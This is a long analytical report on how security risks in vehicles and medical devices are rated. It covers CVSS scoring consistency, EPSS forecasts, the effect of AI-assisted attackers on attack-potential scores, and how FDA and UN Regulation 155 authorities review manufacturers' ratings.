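| A flaw in the Chrome browser | Attack vector | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| A malicious document opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| A web attack that starts when the victim clicks a link | User interaction | Required, 76% | 0.25 |
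| A web attack that starts when the victim visits a page | User interaction | Required, 58% | 0.02 |
| Five vulnerabilities | Scope | Unchanged, about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Disagreements this large can change a feasibility rating. Suppose an attack like the one on Acrobat has low complexity and needs no privileges, but somebody has to open the file. Its exploitability sub-score is 1.83 (low) if the attack vector is rated as local and 2.84 (medium) if it is rated as network. About 60% of the participants would therefore have rated its feasibility low and 40% medium. Similarly, a rating can be medium or high depending on whether visiting a web page counts as user interaction.

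Wunder and colleagues left out attack complexity and required privileges because the answers depend too much on the particular system. Participants still commented more often that they lacked the context to judge these two metrics than the other three. Attack complexity also decides whether the telematics attack is rated medium or high, so the metric that matters most in that example remains untested.

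Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave at least one vulnerability a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated assessments, 67 gave the same severity level as before, 27 a higher one and 24 a lower one. The nearly equal numbers of increases and decreases suggest that people were inconsistent, not that they had learned to be stricter. The severity levels are based on the full CVSS score, so some of the changes may come from the questions about damage.

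Participants who had used CVSS for longer did no better, but those who consulted the official documentation while scoring did. About 30% of participants had never read it. One participant reported arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to lower the score to a level that seemed right, so the score reflected an opinion formed before the formula was applied.

Companies may do better than these individuals. Participants reported that about ten people usually take part in an assessment, and 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores. Discussion can correct a misread definition, but it can also produce a rule that other companies don't share. Ratings would then be consistent within each company but differ between a carmaker and its supplier.

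NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics* (2024) gives a more favourable result for vehicles. It compares CVSS answers from the Automotive Security Research Group with NIST's own, and 171 of 200 match (85.5%). But NIST gives reasons where it departs from the group's answers, so its analysts were apparently reviewing those answers instead of scoring independently, which probably raised the match rate.

Rating attack potential requires harder judgments than CVSS does, such as how many weeks an unfamiliar attack will take, and there seems to be no comparable study of it. Reviews of the method show only how much it depends on opinion. Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies*, selected 23 papers from 3,929 search results. Of the 19 methods in their main comparison, 12 list experts' knowledge as a source of the ratings. Benyahya and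 colleagues warn that experts may be overconfident or underconfident and that the methods don't record which.

In a later paper, *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025), Benyahya, Collen and colleagues found that six of the seven steps in the standard's process depend on expert opinion. They propose accompanying each risk with an "objectivity index", the average of four scores from 0 to 1 for the experts' certainty, review by other groups, use of measurable tools, and impartiality. But the experts score themselves, so an overconfident team would rate its certainty highly and get a better index. A simpler check would be for two teams to score the same attack path independently and for the company to keep both results. For the telematics attack, a one-week difference between their time estimates could change the rating.

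### Scores and later exploitation

Analysts could agree perfectly and still be wrong about what attackers will do. For published software vulnerabilities, researchers can check a score against later events.

In an influential early test, *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones that had no recorded exploitation. If a high CVSS base score, which describes the flaw itself, were a good warning sign, it would be much more common among the exploited vulnerabilities. They found that fixing a vulnerability just because its CVSS score was high reduced risk no more than picking vulnerabilities at random. Two signs that depend on what attackers have done were more useful. Published exploit code was a better warning sign than a high score, and the sale of an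 exploit on criminal markets was the best.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, publishes a score for each recorded vulnerability and updates the scores daily. A machine learning model, trained on exploitation that network sensors have observed, calculates the scores from features such as the vendor, the vulnerability's age, published exploit code and online discussion. FIRST released the fourth version of the model in 2025.

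In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared EPSS, CVSS and two other systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems agreed very little, with only five vulnerabilities in the top 100 of all four, according to a summary in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026). Koscinski and colleagues also examined vulnerabilities in the US government's public catalogue of those known to have been exploited. Fewer than 20% of these had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS before they entered the catalogue.

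The researchers conclude that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation, but the 0.5 threshold is a strict test for a forecast of rare events. Suppose EPSS gives 1,000 vulnerabilities a 2% chance each and attackers exploit 20 of them. The forecast would be exactly right, even though none of the 20 scored above 0.5. A fairer test is whether attackers exploit about 2% of the vulnerabilities that score 2%, and about 30% of those that score 30%. A more damaging finding, which Hellsten and colleagues also cite, is that over 22% of the exploited vulnerabilities had no EPSS score before attackers used them, so no threshold would have flagged them in time.

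Vulnerabilities that attackers later exploited tended to have higher CVSS scores. But too many others also fell into the high categories, so a company that followed CVSS would catch more of the dangerous vulnerabilities mainly by fixing more vulnerabilities overall.

Few vulnerabilities are ever exploited. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), over 100,000 new vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, and the security company VulnCheck put the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. The share depends on which list of exploited vulnerabilities one uses. The US government's catalogue, which is limited to certain kinds of evidence and products, contained 984 entries in August 2023, about 0.5% of all vulnerabilities recorded up to then. Both percentages are minimums because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

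### FDA's claim, tested against EPSS

EPSS uses historical data and a model to quantify the likelihood that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability. FDA maintains that manufacturers cannot quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling, which is wrong as a general statement about deliberate attacks.

NIST proposed a related metric in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025). It combines a vulnerability's past EPSS scores into a probability that somebody has already exploited it:

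probability of past exploitation ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the EPSS score at the start of one 30-day period. A vulnerability that scored 2% in twelve successive periods has a probability of at least 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%, of having been exploited. The formula assumes that the periods are independent. NIST proposed the formula but could not yet measure its accuracy without data from industry.

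The infusion pump's maker could use these tools for some of its vulnerabilities, but not for the one that worries it most, a flaw in the pump's dose commands that only the maker knows about. EPSS only scores vulnerabilities with a public record, so this flaw has no score. Publishing it to get a score would change the likelihood of attack that the maker wants to estimate.

If the pump also contains a bought-in operating system with a published flaw, there is a score, but it answers a different question:

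| | What EPSS estimates | What the pump's maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any system anywhere with the flaw | One of its 10,000 pumps |
| Event | Somebody attempts to exploit the flaw | A patient receives the wrong dose |
| Period | The next 30 days | The years the pump stays in use |
| Evidence | Exploitation that sensors can see | Attacks inside hospitals, where there may be few sensors |

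Suppose the operating system's flaw scores 40%. Attackers may well use it somewhere this month, most likely against office computers. They may be far less likely to use it on a pump, and even less likely to then change a dose. The score is still a good reason to issue an update, since ransomware spreading through the hospital could disable pumps that nobody targeted.

Ratings can also cover very different periods. Hellsten and colleagues extended EPSS scores from 30 days to a year by assuming that the scores stay constant, which they acknowledge is naive. A score of 0.1% becomes about 1.2% over a year, and 1% becomes 11.5%. They needed the longer period because devices such as those in power substations have very low scores. They say this is because criminals find it hard to make money from attacking such devices.

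A forecast based on past attacks may therefore fail when the attacker has a motive other than money. Hellsten and colleagues tested the scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. Those attackers cut off electricity and demanded no ransom. A model trained mostly on attacks by criminals seeking money will give low scores to targets that interest only a hostile state or a person with a grudge, and a medical device could be such a target.

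FDA's claim therefore holds for an undisclosed flaw in a single product, which is the usual case when the agency reviews a new device. The claim is too strong for published flaws in common components.

### The case for using probabilities anyway

Some analysts want probabilities even when they have little data. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating losses from security incidents, divides risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. Analysts give a range for each. Benyahya and colleagues describe a vehicle method by Vogt and others that builds on FAIR and uses repeated random sampling to turn uncertain inputs into a range of results.

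The main argument for this approach is that a company can't avoid judging frequency. If the pump's maker spends a million dollars on one vulnerability and nothing on another, it has in effect judged that harm from the first is likely enough to justify the money. Stating the estimate lets colleagues argue with it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the pump maker's experts expect someone to try to change a dose on any of its pumps between once in 1,000 years and once in ten years. They think an attempt would have a 50% to 100% chance of success on the pump as sold, and a 1% to 10% chance once the pump checks who sent each command.

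| | As sold | With the sender check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest successful attacks | 1 in 2,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Most successful attacks | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 100 years |

The absolute figures are too vague to compare with the valve's one serious injury every four years, but the reduction is more informative. The check makes success 5 to 100 times less likely, whatever the number of attempts, as long as it doesn't change how many people try. The change from high to low exploitability didn't show the size of the improvement.

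Another advantage of probabilities over ratings such as "low feasibility" is that experience can prove them wrong. If a group of experts gives each of 200 events a 10% chance and 80 happen, the group is badly calibrated and can learn from it.

However, one manufacturer may never collect enough outcomes to test its estimates. Ten years without an attack on the pump would be consistent with almost every estimate in the range above. Manufacturers would have to pool their forecasts and incident records to learn much, but they have commercial reasons to keep both private. A figure such as "one in 2,000 years" may also lose its range as it passes from the security team to managers and then to a regulator, and so be given more weight than anyone intended.

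Both sides have a point, but about different uses. A company can use a range of probabilities to compare controls or decide how much to spend. An expert's guess at how many people will try an attack is not enough to show a regulator that a risk is acceptable, and for that purpose FDA is right to prefer asking how hard the attack is.

### Motive and the market for attacks

The number of attempted attacks depends on motive, which none of the standard's three methods scores. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) argues that this omission makes the ratings misleading for some of the most common attacks on vehicles.

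Their main concern is owners who tamper with their own vehicles. An owner might pay a workshop to reprogram the engine for more power, or to disable the filter that removes soot from a diesel exhaust. Such an owner has unlimited time and access to the vehicle, yet the attack vector method rates the attack very low because it requires physical access.

Oberti and colleagues first tried to correct this with social media data. Their software searched Twitter for hashtags such as "dpfdelete" (a DPF is a diesel particulate filter) and calculated how much attention each kind of tampering attracted. The framework then adjusted the standard's ratings for attacks that owners approve of, but not for attacks by outsiders. For engine reprogramming, it rated physical attacks as the most important when it counted all posts, but attacks through the diagnostic socket as the most important when it counted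 only recent ones.

Their second method puts a price on the attack. For diesel filters on excavators in Europe, they estimated 1,406 potential buyers for one large manufacturer's machines and an average price of €360 for a device that defeats the filter. The market is therefore worth 1,406 × €360, or €506,160 a year. Making each device costs €50, so a seller earns €310 on it. If three sellers share the market equally, each can spend this much on developing the attack before it loses money:

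1,406 × €310 ÷ 3 ≈ €145,286

They conclude that the manufacturer should design the filter's electronics to withstand an attacker who spends up to that amount. This is a much more concrete target than "very low feasibility", and a penetration tester could work to a similar budget.

The €145,286 is what the market would support spending on an attack, so a higher figure means that attackers can afford to spend more. Oberti and colleagues describe a higher figure as meaning a less feasible attack, which would be true if it measured what the attack actually costs. The figure also depends heavily on the number of sellers. A seller with no competitors could spend €435,860, so a manufacturer that had designed for a third of that would be underprotected.

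The framework is convincing for tampering because the attackers advertise to customers, using prices and hashtags. Somebody who wants to kill a hospital patient has nothing to advertise or sell, so the framework would put the market value of that attack at zero. Social media posts are also easy to fake, as the researchers acknowledge, so a manufacturer's competitor or an attacker could distort the ratings.

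Another problem is that the framework includes motive in the feasibility rating. If a thousand more people want to disable the filter, the rating goes up, even though the filter is as hard to disable as before. An engineer who sees a "high" rating can't tell whether to strengthen the electronics or to expect more attempts.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) rates how likely someone is to start a deliberate attack separately from how likely the attack is to cause harm once it starts. For the first rating, the analyst considers the attacker's capability, intent and targeting, meaning how specifically the attacker pursues this organisation. A table then combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood. All three use a five-level scale from very low to very high.

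Rating the likelihood of an attempt separately from the likelihood that an attack causes harm would distinguish a pump on a general ward from an identical pump attached to a head of state. An attack on either pump would be very likely to cause harm once somebody started it. If an attempt is unlikely on the general ward, NIST's example table gives a moderate overall likelihood. If an attempt on the head of state is highly likely, the table gives a very high overall likelihood. The record would still show that both pumps are equally exploitable.

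The weakness of NIST's approach is that the analyst still has to guess what unknown attackers want, which FDA and Ladkin were trying to avoid. A manufacturer sells the same pump to every hospital and rarely knows who the patients are, so hospitals are better placed to judge intent and targeting. The manufacturer can judge how hard the attack is. Vehicle makers are in a similar position, except with tampering, where the owner is the likely attacker and the motive is well known.

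Dominic and others' (2016) method for automated vehicles, one of those Benyahya and colleagues reviewed, does score attackers' motivation, along with feasibility and impact. As with NIST's approach, users can record a change in motive without rating the vehicle as easier to attack.

### Attackers who use AI

AI that finds and exploits flaws affects the ratings more directly than motive does. Attack potential ratings measure the time and expertise an attack requires, and AI may reduce both.

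In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice.

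Later evidence on finding flaws is stronger. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, although experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. On the standard's scale, several experts working for more than six months score 27 points for time and expertise alone, enough for a rating of very low feasibility, while one expert working for less than a week scores 7. VulnCheck attributes most of the doubling in recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 to AI.

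The distinction between finding and exploiting a flaw matters because the standard's elapsed time includes both. The telematics attack takes up to a month and scores 22 points. The table shows how different kinds of help from AI would change its score, if the other three factors stay the same:

| Effect of AI | Time | Expertise | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 22 | Low | 3 |
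| Exploit takes a day, but the search for a flaw still takes three weeks | 4 | 6 | 22 | Low | 3 |
| An expert finishes within a week | 1 | 6 | 19 | Medium | 4 |
| A proficient attacker finishes within a week | 1 | 3 | 16 | Medium | 4 |
| A layman finishes within a week | 1 | 0 | 13 | High | 5 |

The search for a flaw takes most of the month, so the rating doesn't change if AI speeds up only the writing of the exploit. If AI also speeds up the search, feasibility rises to medium, even if an expert is still needed. A published flaw needs no search, so writing the exploit faster shortens nearly all the remaining work. This leaves old cars and medical devices that no longer receive updates especially exposed.

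Designs that rely on an attacker needing months of research lose the most points. The supplier that added a secret key to the brake controller claimed that an attacker would need six months to obtain it, for a total of 35 points. If AI cut this to one month, the total would fall to 22. The attack feasibility rating would rise from very low to low, and the supplier would miss its target with no change in the product.

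The other factors probably change less. An attacker who needs the car in a workshop still needs it there, and AI can't replace an instrument that sends an electromagnetic pulse into a chip. Knowledge of the item is harder to judge. The 7 points for the telematics attack depend on the car's message format being confidential, but an AI system that can analyse the unit's software might work out the format.

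Analysts also need a rule for scoring the AI itself. A capable model available by monthly subscription is standard equipment, but one released only to selected organisations is closer to bespoke equipment, which scores 7 points. Such a restriction may not last long. In June 2026, two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The rating then depends partly on whether the attacker can get around those safeguards.

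Ratings based on CVSS exploitability or attack vector barely change when an attack comes to need less time or expertise, because neither method scores those factors. They therefore go out of date more slowly than ratings based on attack potential. The telematics attack stays at medium under CVSS exploitability and high under attack vector, though the CVSS rating could rise to high if AI can write an exploit that defeats the unit's memory protection every time.

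It is less clear that AI has made attackers try more often. The share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% in 2026 while the total more than doubled. The number of exploited vulnerabilities must therefore have roughly doubled too, but attackers may just have had more flaws to choose from. Many of the 2026 vulnerabilities are only months old, so attackers may yet exploit more of them.

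Epoch AI's seven months make little difference for a product with a long life. A car that goes on sale in 2027 may still be on the road in 2040, and if AI keeps improving, an attack that takes an expert six months today could take much less time long before then. A carmaker that follows Breier and Hou's advice and rates the follower has already given up most of the credit for elapsed time. A carmaker that still relies on elapsed time would need to state which AI tools its analysts assumed the attacker had, and rate the attack again when those tools improve.

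## How regulators judge the ratings

Manufacturers have to show their ratings to a regulator before a new product goes on sale. In the United States, the FDA reviews the security file for a medical device. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a national approval authority reviews the file for a car with help from a technical service, an organisation that tests and assesses vehicles for the authority. Neither system prescribes a scoring method, so reviewers have to judge ratings that companies produced in different ways.

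### What FDA expects in a submission

In its 2026 guidance, FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how they arrived at their ratings. For the infusion pump, the explanation might look like this:

| What FDA recommends submitting | What the pump's maker could submit |
|---|---|
| The method for scoring risks before and after mitigation | Three levels of exploitability, five of severity, and the rules for choosing among them |
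| The acceptance criteria | The matrix that separates controlled from uncontrolled risks |
| The method for transferring security risks to the safety file | An entry for the changed dose with its severity and controls, a blank P1, and a reference to the security file |
| Traceability between the threat model, the risk assessment and the tests | Links from the forged dose command to its rating, to the sender check, and to the tests of that check |

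The links let a reviewer follow a rating through the file. Suppose the maker lowers the exploitability rating from high to low because the pump now checks who sent each command. The reviewer can look for a test in which the pump rejected a forged command. There should also be a test that replays an old but genuine command, because without it the low rating rests on an untested claim.

A reviewer can also check that each rating is consistent with the assumptions in the threat model, such as a hostile hospital network.

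For penetration tests, FDA asks manufacturers to report who the testers were, how independent they were of the designers, what they tried, how long they spent and what they found. If an outside company did the testing, FDA asks for its original report. The manufacturer should also explain why it left any finding unfixed or postponed the fix.

The time testers spent on an attack helps regulators judge a rating. If two testers try for ten working days to get past the sender check and fail, that is reasonable evidence against an attack that takes a skilled person a few days. It is little evidence against one that takes six months, and the maker's low rating is supposed to hold for the whole life of the pump. Success would be much more informative, because a low rating is hard to defend after two people have broken the control in ten working days.

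FDA asks how the manufacturer discovered each known vulnerability, to judge whether its search was thorough. A manufacturer may list few vulnerabilities because its device is secure or because it searched carelessly.

In its 2020 review of MITRE's rubric, FDA criticised tables of before-and-after scores. In its 2026 guidance, FDA still asks for the scoring method before and after mitigation, but also for diagrams and descriptions of the whole system, which it can use to judge whether the design is adequate. A drop in the dose command's score from high to low would not reassure a reviewer who noticed an unprotected maintenance port in the diagram.

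### How a low rating can shrink an FDA submission

The more cybersecurity risk a manufacturer finds in its device, the more documentation FDA expects. In FDA's example, the manufacturer of a thermometer with no connections may conclude that the risks are limited and that a few security controls are enough. If the thermometer connects to a network, or if other equipment uses its readings to control something critical to safety, FDA expects much more design work and evidence.

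This saves effort on simple devices, but a manufacturer that underrates its risks may also give reviewers less material to catch the mistake. FDA limits the problem by tying part of the documentation to facts that don't depend on a rating. For instance, a device with network access should come with more descriptions of how it handles security in use than one with only a USB port. A manufacturer that leaves out one of the standard descriptions of the system should explain why.

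Reviewers also see the results of a manufacturer's process more than the process. Under the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, FDA does not evaluate compliance with its quality system regulation as part of the decision. A reviewer can therefore find that the pump's rating lacks support, but can't tell from the application whether a second team at the same company would have given the same rating.

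### Two approvals for a car

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a carmaker to have two approvals. One is a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, which includes the processes it uses to find, rate and treat risks. The other is an approval for each vehicle type, a group of vehicles with essentially the same electronics and connections.

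These paragraphs of the regulation determine how an authority deals with the ratings for a vehicle type:

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7.3.3 | The carmaker carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat in Part A of Annex 5 and any other relevant risk |
| 7.3.4 | It protects the vehicle with proportionate mitigations, including those in Annex 5 that are relevant to the risks it identified |
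| 7.3.6 | Before approval, it tests whether its security measures work |
| 5.1.1 | The authority or technical service checks the documents, including the risk assessment, the design information behind it, the mitigations and the test results |
| 5.1.2 | The authority or technical service tests a vehicle to verify that the carmaker has implemented the measures it documented, concentrating on risks the carmaker rated high |
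| 5.1.3 | The authority or technical service refuses approval if the carmaker overlooked threats in Annex 5, left identified risks unprotected or did too little testing |

An authority must also refuse approval if the carmaker doesn't provide enough information to assess the vehicle. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval. A carmaker therefore has to answer for risks from its suppliers' parts.

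None of these paragraphs prescribes how to rate a risk. The regulation defines risk as the "potential" that a threat will exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and harm an organisation or individual. This definition doesn't require a probability.

The UN's interpretation document gives more detail but doesn't choose a method either. The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, Italy's transport ministry, reproduces much of it in its approval criteria, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). Under the UN document, a carmaker's process may include determining the "feasibility/likelihood of attack" for every attack path. The slash makes feasibility and likelihood interchangeable, although feasibility leaves out whether anyone will attempt the attack. Carmakers can also base their evidence on ISO/SAE 21434. A carmaker could therefore rate the telematics attack by attack potential, CVSS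 exploitability or attack vector, and presumably by estimating a probability.

The list in Annex 5 makes it harder to leave a threat out, but it doesn't stop a carmaker from rating one too low. The list includes, for example, staff who abuse their access to the servers that communicate with cars, and attacks that stop those servers from working. The carmaker has to consider both threats, but it decides how feasible they are. The interpretation document allows a carmaker to conclude that a threat is "not relevant" or poses "negligible risks", and to argue that a negligible risk needs no mitigation.

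### Why a low rating draws less testing

Technical services can't test everything, so concentrating on the worst risks makes sense. But the carmaker decides which risks those are, and a lower rating makes a test less likely.

In an invented example, a carmaker lists 60 risks and rates ten of them high. The technical service has time for eight tests and spends six on the high risks and two on the rest, choosing at random within each group. A high risk then has a 60% chance of being tested. If the analysts lower its rating to medium, that chance falls to about 4%.

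The telematics attack shows how easily this could happen without dishonesty. For the same car, its risk value is 5 when rated by attack vector, but 2 when rated by attack potential if the analysts expect five weeks' work instead of four. The technical service would almost certainly test a risk of 5 and might well skip a risk of 2.

The regulation doesn't specify whether "high" refers to the rating before or after the carmaker adds its controls. The rating before controls makes more sense. Once the supplier has protected the braking commands with a secret key, its analysts rate the attack very low. If the technical service chooses what to test from the ratings after controls, it will tend to skip the key, which is most worth testing because the low rating depends on it.

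A low rating can also leave the technical service with no measure to test. Under paragraph 5.1.2, the technical service tests vehicles to confirm that the carmaker has implemented the measures it documented. If the carmaker rates the telematics attack as negligible and adds no protection, there is no measure to confirm. To object, the technical service would have to reject the reasoning in the file.

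Several other rules limit the advantage of a low rating. UNECE requires technical services to focus their sampling on high risks but not limit it to them, so they can also check a few low ones. The carmaker must test all the measures it relies on, regardless of what a technical service later samples. It must also keep its risk assessment up to date and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its mitigations still work. If the report or the carmaker's response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the carmaker's management system.

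The first of these limits depends on how the technical service uses it. Suppose that ten of the 50 lower ratings in the invented example are wrong. Two random tests have a 36% chance of including at least one of the ten, and three more tests would nearly double that chance, to 69%. The testers would still have to recognise the mistake, which is more likely if they try to attack the car than if they only confirm that a documented measure exists.

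Authorities could test the threats in Annex 5 one by one instead of relying on a carmaker's ratings. A fixed list would be harder to manipulate, but it would miss attacks that nobody had thought of when it was written. According to *UN R155* (2022), a page on the vehicle rule-making website GlobalAutoRegs, a UN workshop in 2022 concluded that Annex 5 should not become a checklist and that the regulation had an effect mainly because it required threat analysis and risk assessment.

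### How Italy scores a carmaker

Italy's criteria show most concretely what an authority does with a risk assessment. Assessors score each requirement 2, 1 or 0 and calculate the average. Both the carmaker's management system and the vehicle type need an average of at least 1.7 to pass, and a single zero means failure. A carmaker whose management system averages at least 1.4 but less than 1.7 makes corrections and is audited again, but a vehicle type that averages less than 1.7 fails.

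The checklist for the management system has 14 items and the one for the vehicle type has eight. If every item applies, the averages work out like this:

| Result, if no item scores 0 | Management system | Vehicle type |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Up to four items score 1 | Up to two items score 1 |
| Corrections and a second audit | Five to eight items score 1 | Not available |
| Fail | Nine or more items score 1 | Three or more items score 1 |

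The entire risk assessment is one of the eight items scored for the vehicle type. If assessors find it weak and give it a 1, the vehicle can still pass with a 1 on one other item and 2s on the remaining six, for an average of 1.75. The ratings of individual attack paths are only part of the risk assessment, so a wrong rating for the telematics attack could have little effect on the score, unless the assessors considered the mistake serious enough for a zero.

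The average also lets strong requirements make up for weak ones, much as high points for equipment can make up for low points for expertise in an attack potential score. A carmaker with excellent cryptography and a mediocre risk assessment could get the same average as one with mediocre cryptography and an excellent risk assessment. The second is probably in a better position, since it would have learned from its assessment where its cryptography was weak. The rule about zeros prevents the worst cases.

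The audit of the management system looks more closely at how a carmaker rates risks. Under the criteria from Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, the process for rating and treating risks should fail if any of several faults is present. Three of them concern the ratings directly:

- The assessments have no clearly defined set of assumptions.
- The carmaker assesses a vehicle once and never returns to it.
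- It assesses systems in isolation, without considering how they depend on each other.

A carmaker would commit the first fault if it gave the telematics attack 4 points for time without stating whose time it meant. It would commit the third if it rated the telematics unit and the brake controller separately and never considered an attack on one through the other.

To meet the requirement, the carmaker should also be able to show the "effectiveness and repeatability" of its process for categorising and treating risk. This is demanding if assessors take it literally, because people in the CVSS study often changed their own scores after nine months. Italy sets no minimum level of agreement and doesn't specify how to measure it. A carmaker could have two teams independently rate the same 20 attack paths and submit both sets of results. It could instead submit a written procedure and argue that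 anyone who follows it will reach the same answer, but this is much weaker evidence.

Repeatable ratings can also be consistently wrong, as the attack vector method's rating for an open debug port is.

Another of Italy's criteria is that a carmaker's testing process should fail if it takes suppliers' claims at face value, or if it assumes that a system is secure because no problems have come to light. The criterion would apply to a carmaker that relied on a supplier's unsupported statement that its chip has countermeasures.

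### Seventeen days for a vehicle type

The Italian ministry's timetable shows how much checking is practical. Its maximum times for a vehicle type add up to 17 working days or so, including administration:

| Step | Maximum days |
|---|---|
| Check the management system certificate | 2 |
| Review the documents | 3 |
| Prepare the assessment and tests | 2 |
| Assess the vehicle on site | 3 |
| Repeat tests on the vehicle | 2 |
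| Write the report, communicate the findings and issue the approval | 5 |

The team has three roles, including a cybersecurity expert, but two people can fill them if one is qualified for two. The cybersecurity expert needs five years' experience in a technical service and at least 40 hours of training on the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434. Outside experts normally help with the tests.

Most of the tests repeat ones that the carmaker or an accredited laboratory has already done. The technical service chooses which tests to repeat, based on the risk analysis and the earlier results, and supervises the repeats. Repeating a test can show that the carmaker reported it honestly and that the measure works on the actual vehicle. It is less likely to uncover an attack that the carmaker never thought of testing.

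The assessors also can't determine in two days of tests whether the telematics attack would take an expert four weeks or five. They can ask how the analysts reached their estimate, whether the analysts considered published tools and whether anyone has attempted the attack. They then have to accept the estimate or substitute their own, which would be just as much of a guess.

Italy published these criteria as version 1.0 in July 2022 and planned to revise them as it gained experience. They reflect the interpretation document as it stood then. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles sent further amendments to the interpretation document for a vote in June 2023.

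### How authorities check one another

An approval in one country is supposed to be valid in the others that apply the regulation, so carmakers could benefit from choosing a lenient authority. UNECE tries to prevent this by making authorities share their methods with each other through DETA, a secure database for approval documents.

An authority must upload its assessment methods and criteria at least 14 days before it grants its first approval under the regulation. It must do the same whenever it changes them. The upload must show the minimum performance the authority requires for each item and how the authority verifies it. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment, so an authority that uploads at the last moment could grant its approval on the day the comments are due.

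If the authority can't take a comment into account, the authorities involved seek clarification under the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind the regulation. The UN working party then agrees on a common interpretation, which every authority has to follow. Authorities upload each approval, with supporting documents, within 14 days of granting it. If another country disagrees with an approval, the treaty has a procedure, supported by the working party, for settling the dispute.

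This arrangement is better suited to comparing criteria than individual ratings. A German assessor could see from Italy's criteria that a vehicle type needs an average of 1.7 and object that this is too low. But the assessor would need the carmaker's detailed analysis to object to the 22 points given to the telematics attack. That detail may never reach the database, because the regulation lets a carmaker keep some supporting material on its own premises, open for inspection during the approval.

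The volume of documents is another obstacle. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 23 authorities have uploaded about 153,300 approvals of all kinds to DETA. An upgrade planned for early 2027 should add features for Regulation 155, including a way to message other authorities.

The regulation's lack of fixed criteria has caused difficulty for countries outside the system. In May 2022 an expert from China, which was writing a national standard based on Regulation 155, told the working party that the regulation had no pass or fail criteria. China also had no access to DETA and so couldn't take part in the peer review, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (2022). Italy's averages are one national answer to the lack of criteria, and they make the decision clearer but don't make the underlying ratings more accurate.

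### When two authorities divide the work

One authority can certify a carmaker's management system while another approves its vehicles, so different authorities may check the ratings and how the carmaker produces them. Under Italy's criteria, for example, assessors examine repeatability when they audit the management system, and the ratings for a particular car when they approve the vehicle type. An authority that only approves the vehicle type has to trust that another authority audited the management system properly.

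France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026 that the same authority should certify a carmaker's management system and approve its vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, they argued that this would allow a holistic assessment and make clear which authority the carmaker reports to. Associations of carmakers and suppliers objected that a company using several authorities would need to have the same management system approved several times. The associations proposed letting authorities agree to accept each other's certificates and record the agreement in the approval documents. They had also suggested letting an authority refuse approval if it received too little information about a management system that another authority had certified.

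GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN task force on cybersecurity discussed the matter on 3 September 2026 without reaching a consensus. The industry's compromise could work for judging ratings if the second authority received the audit results for the rating process along with the certificate. The certificate alone shows that the process passed, but not whether the item on rating risks scored a 2 or a 1.

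### Exempting equipment with negligible risk

The working party is also considering a rule for vehicles that one company builds and another modifies, such as a van that a specialist turns into an ambulance. At present, even a simple electronic addition can raise the question of whether the vehicle needs a new cybersecurity assessment. Under the rule, a low rating could mean that no new assessment is needed.

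A May 2026 draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would exempt equipment with "negligible intrinsic cyber security risk". To qualify, the equipment must connect only through an interface the authority has already approved, and installing it must not affect the cybersecurity management system. Ordinary household or business equipment that connects to the vehicle only for power would also be exempt if it is unmodified and meets the relevant regional and national security rules.

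The condition about the connection is easier to check than the risk rating. An assessor can see from a wiring diagram whether a refrigerator in the ambulance draws only power from the vehicle. Deciding whether a new display has negligible "intrinsic" risk takes judgment, and the company that wants the exemption makes that decision first. It would have to list the added components and functions, describe how they connect to the original vehicle, and argue that the risk is negligible.

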